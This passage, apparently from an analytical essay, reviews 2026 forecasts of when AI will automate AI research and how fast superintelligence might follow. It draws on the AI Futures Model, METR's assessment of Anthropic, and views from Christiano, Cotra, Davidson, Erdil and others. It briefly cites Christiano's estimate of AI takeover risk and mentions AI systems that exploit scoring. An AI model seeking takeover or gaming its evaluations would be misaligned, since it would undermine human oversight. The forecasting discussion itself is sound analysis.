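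Adoption could also speed up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of AI is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50 to run today would cost less than $4 a year from now, though the cost of checking the result wouldn't fall with it.

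Economists disagree about how large the eventual gains will be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees potential for massive productivity gains, with Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who doubts that AI will have very large effects on the economy. Acemoglu's argument dates from 2024 and depends on assumptions about which tasks AI can do. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI can do far more now, so the argument needs updating. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even 10% a year would be well short of the 19% that Christiano's test requires.

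Predecessor systems may have their most important effect on AI research, which is too small a part of the economy for that effect to show up in output. Suppose AI researchers produce work worth $50 billion a year, or 0.05% of world output. If AI made them ten times as productive and the extra work were equally valuable, world output would rise by less than half a percent. Predecessors could therefore double the pace of AI progress, as METR thinks has roughly happened at Anthropic, while economic growth looked almost normal.

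## Forecasts that combine a date with a takeoff speed

Predecessor systems could speed up AI research for some time before economic growth changed much, so many forecasters now start from how well AI does research. They try to predict both when AI will take over AI research and how quickly AI will improve afterwards.

A cruder method is to extrapolate revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Although this trend is smooth, it implies a sudden takeoff by Christiano's output test, because AI revenue would rise from a little over 1% of world output at the end of 2028 to nearly all of it three years later. Growth of 4.1-fold a year also exceeds the threefold threshold for a sudden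 takeoff under perfect substitution. The group gives this method some weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### The AI Futures Model

The group relies more on its AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI takes over AI research, starting with coding. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers originally predicted when one would arrive by guessing what METR time horizon it would need and extrapolating the trend. They let the trend slow if growth in chips and staff slows, and accelerate if AI speeds up research or if longer horizons turn out to be easier to reach.

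An Automated Coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but chips still limit how many a company can run. Progress then depends on research taste, the modellers' term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and can do all the research itself.

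From then on, takeoff speed depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. In the simulations, some takeoffs go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while others stall.

The same simulation therefore produces a date and a takeoff speed, but the forecasters don't accept both outputs equally. With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. But Lifland moved the median date later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo considers the model the best existing one of an intelligence explosion but trusts its takeoff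 speeds less than its dates. Data support only some of its parameters, and the rest are guesses.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The December model had pushed the group's dates back by several years, but they came forward again in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because of Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, this second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, and it reflects a new judgment about the milestone rather than the trend.

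Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its forecast dates were only slightly earlier than the previous ones.

The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had a probability under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their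 probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Anyone at the upper end of that range must expect only months between AI that replaces the best AI researchers and AI that outdoes experts in nearly everything.

They used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
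| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up researchers | Mid-2028 | Researchers' own reports |
| Extending the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores, with two assumptions about past speed-ups |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | The assumption that software alone can drive an explosion |
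| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's assessment |

The simple extrapolations of research taste and of Anthropic's automation levels don't allow for AI speeding up its own development further, so their dates could be too late. The extrapolation from researchers' reports has the same limitation, but people may also exaggerate how much AI helps them.

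The restricted version of the full model does include further speed-ups, and it gives the earliest date. The modellers ran many simulations and kept those in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

Restricting the runs this way is questionable. If a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance, then either the model is flawed or the outcome didn't happen as reported. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that METR's estimate is right and that the model is still reliable for predicting what follows. The group looked for the flaw and reached no strong conclusion.

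### If judgment improves more slowly

The forecasts are very sensitive to how fast research taste improves. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post that builds a variant of the model.

Suppose the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median one, as we would expect of the best of about 500 people, and that AI matches the median researcher in September 2026. At the 2025 pace, AI would catch up with the best researcher in a year. At twice that pace it would take six months, so SAR would arrive in March 2027, close to the restricted model's date. A later milestone in the model is an AI researcher that surpasses the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median. That is another six standard deviations,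 or one more year at the doubled pace. If taste improved half as fast, both steps would take twice as long, so a single guess about how fast taste improves affects both the timeline and takeoff speed.

ronbodkin divides taste into two skills. Transfer is skill at finding improvements in small experiments that still work at full scale. Validity is skill at judging whether a better score means the model is better at what people want. AI can practise transfer because the larger experiment shows whether a prediction was right. Validity is harder to practise, since it requires tests in the real world and ways to catch systems that exploit the scoring. The variant assumes that validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress, while transfer keeps improving by three.

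TED-AI arrives in February 2029 if validity improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year, and in June 2027 if it improves by three, as the other skills do. Progress on validity is six times slower in the first case, but the delay is only 20 months because gains in the other skills still compound. The 0.5 is an assumption, though models' poor results on METR's and Epoch AI's open-ended tasks suggest that validity does lag. If ronbodkin is right, very useful predecessors would also be around for longer, superb at checkable research but needing people to decide what was worth measuring.

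### Cotra, Christiano and Patel

In 2020 Cotra's method gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2052. In November 2026 Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Better AI speeds up researchers, who then improve AI sooner, and Cotra estimates that researchers already work about ten times as fast, which leaves little time for this to compound. The extrapolation has the same weakness as the labour estimate, because if today's speed-up is smaller than Cotra estimates, AI would need more rounds of improvement before it could do the research alone.

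Christiano's change is more striking because in 2018 he expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer 10% than 1%. If superintelligence did arrive that soon, his 2018 prediction would very likely fail, because output would have almost no time to double beforehand.

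His reasoning about predecessors could still hold in that future. Investors funded useful systems early, as he predicted, and those systems are already speeding up AI research.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and will then match the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

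Much of this argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies don't need AI to do either. Mathematicians value a long list of settled conjectures only as a means to understanding concepts, but AI companies would be delighted with a long list of methods that make training more efficient, even if no one understands why they work. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

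The comparison is good evidence that AI will find many improvements of this kind. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because a computer can check a mathematical proof immediately and without experiments, while checking whether a training method works at full scale may require a very expensive training run.

Davidson makes the distinction between date and speed explicit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

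- More capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, because labour seems to have grown a great deal while ECI rose by about two years' worth of progress.
- More labour increases total research effort, despite limited chips. The evidence here is only slightly better than before. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme shortage of compute. But chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
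- More research effort makes AI more capable. This step looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent acceleration probably had causes other than AI.

The acceleration needs an explanation even if AI didn't cause it. If research effort grew less than METR thinks, each unit of effort achieved more, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up a lot. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way" and is less confident in one than the AI Futures Project is.

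### Longer timelines

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argued that full automation was probably decades away. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still has a median of 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

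Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can drive an explosion with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn, will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's 2024 work estimated returns to research slightly below 1 for chess programs, which points towards the more cautious view, although estimates for other areas were higher.

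Erdil's two numinous-looking figures fit together once we separate the ways AI could arrive.

Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is about ten percentage points a year, and the remaining 30 points before the 2040 median come to fewer than three a year. These rates are approximate because the milestones differ slightly. If transformative AI arrives very soon, it will probably be through a software explosion, and takeoff will be sudden. Without one, progress depends on getting more chips and data, which delays arrival by many years. Someone who heard only the 2040 median would underestimate how much risk Erdil sees in the next two years.

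Their predictions for 2027 are different enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Doubts about the November forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later had second thoughts. The main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI could automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds about that step.

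Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Companies have good reason to give researchers more chips when AI makes those researchers more productive, so faster growth in experimental compute seems likely.

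The third objection is to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This figure leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, so Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was probably higher, though not by much.

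Mowshowitz is closer to the AI Futures Project but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks many of them should have changed their views months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration.

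One can accept the direction of these forecasts without accepting their speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone could expect an early SAR and still expect a long delay before transformative AI.

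### Surveys and interviews

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project cites both dates as signs that most experts haven't thought much about the question. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

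The same survey described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A small majority of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. So a researcher could give a date decades away and still take a very fast takeoff seriously. The respondents answered before most of the progress that forecasters cite today.

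Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI development, gradually changing from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

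The interviews were semi-structured, so participants could discuss the subject in their own terms, and the sample was too small to estimate what researchers in general believe. But the agreement is evidence about the gap, because even participants who disagreed about an explosion expected useful predecessor systems to come first. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have careers and often money invested in AI's success.

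### Track records and shared evidence

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they predicted would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

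The AI Futures Project's record is less clear. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later data raised this to about 75%. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. But by November, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may be helping researchers more at a given level of ability than *AI 2027* assumed, as Davidson now thinks, or the estimate of its help may be too high.

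The November forecasts share evidence and contributors, so their agreement adds less confidence than it seems to. The AI Futures Project, Cotra, Davidson and Patel all rely on METR's assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in it. The AI Futures Project and Cotra also use Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post, an *AI 2027* co-author worked with Patel on the essay, and ronbodkin's variant starts from the AI Futures Project's model. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.3-fold instead of twofold, in which case most of these forecasts would move later.

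Evidence from other companies would be more independent. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although many people had stopped counting it as a leading developer. He also notes that its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, so this is suggestive rather than strong evidence against an early takeoff.
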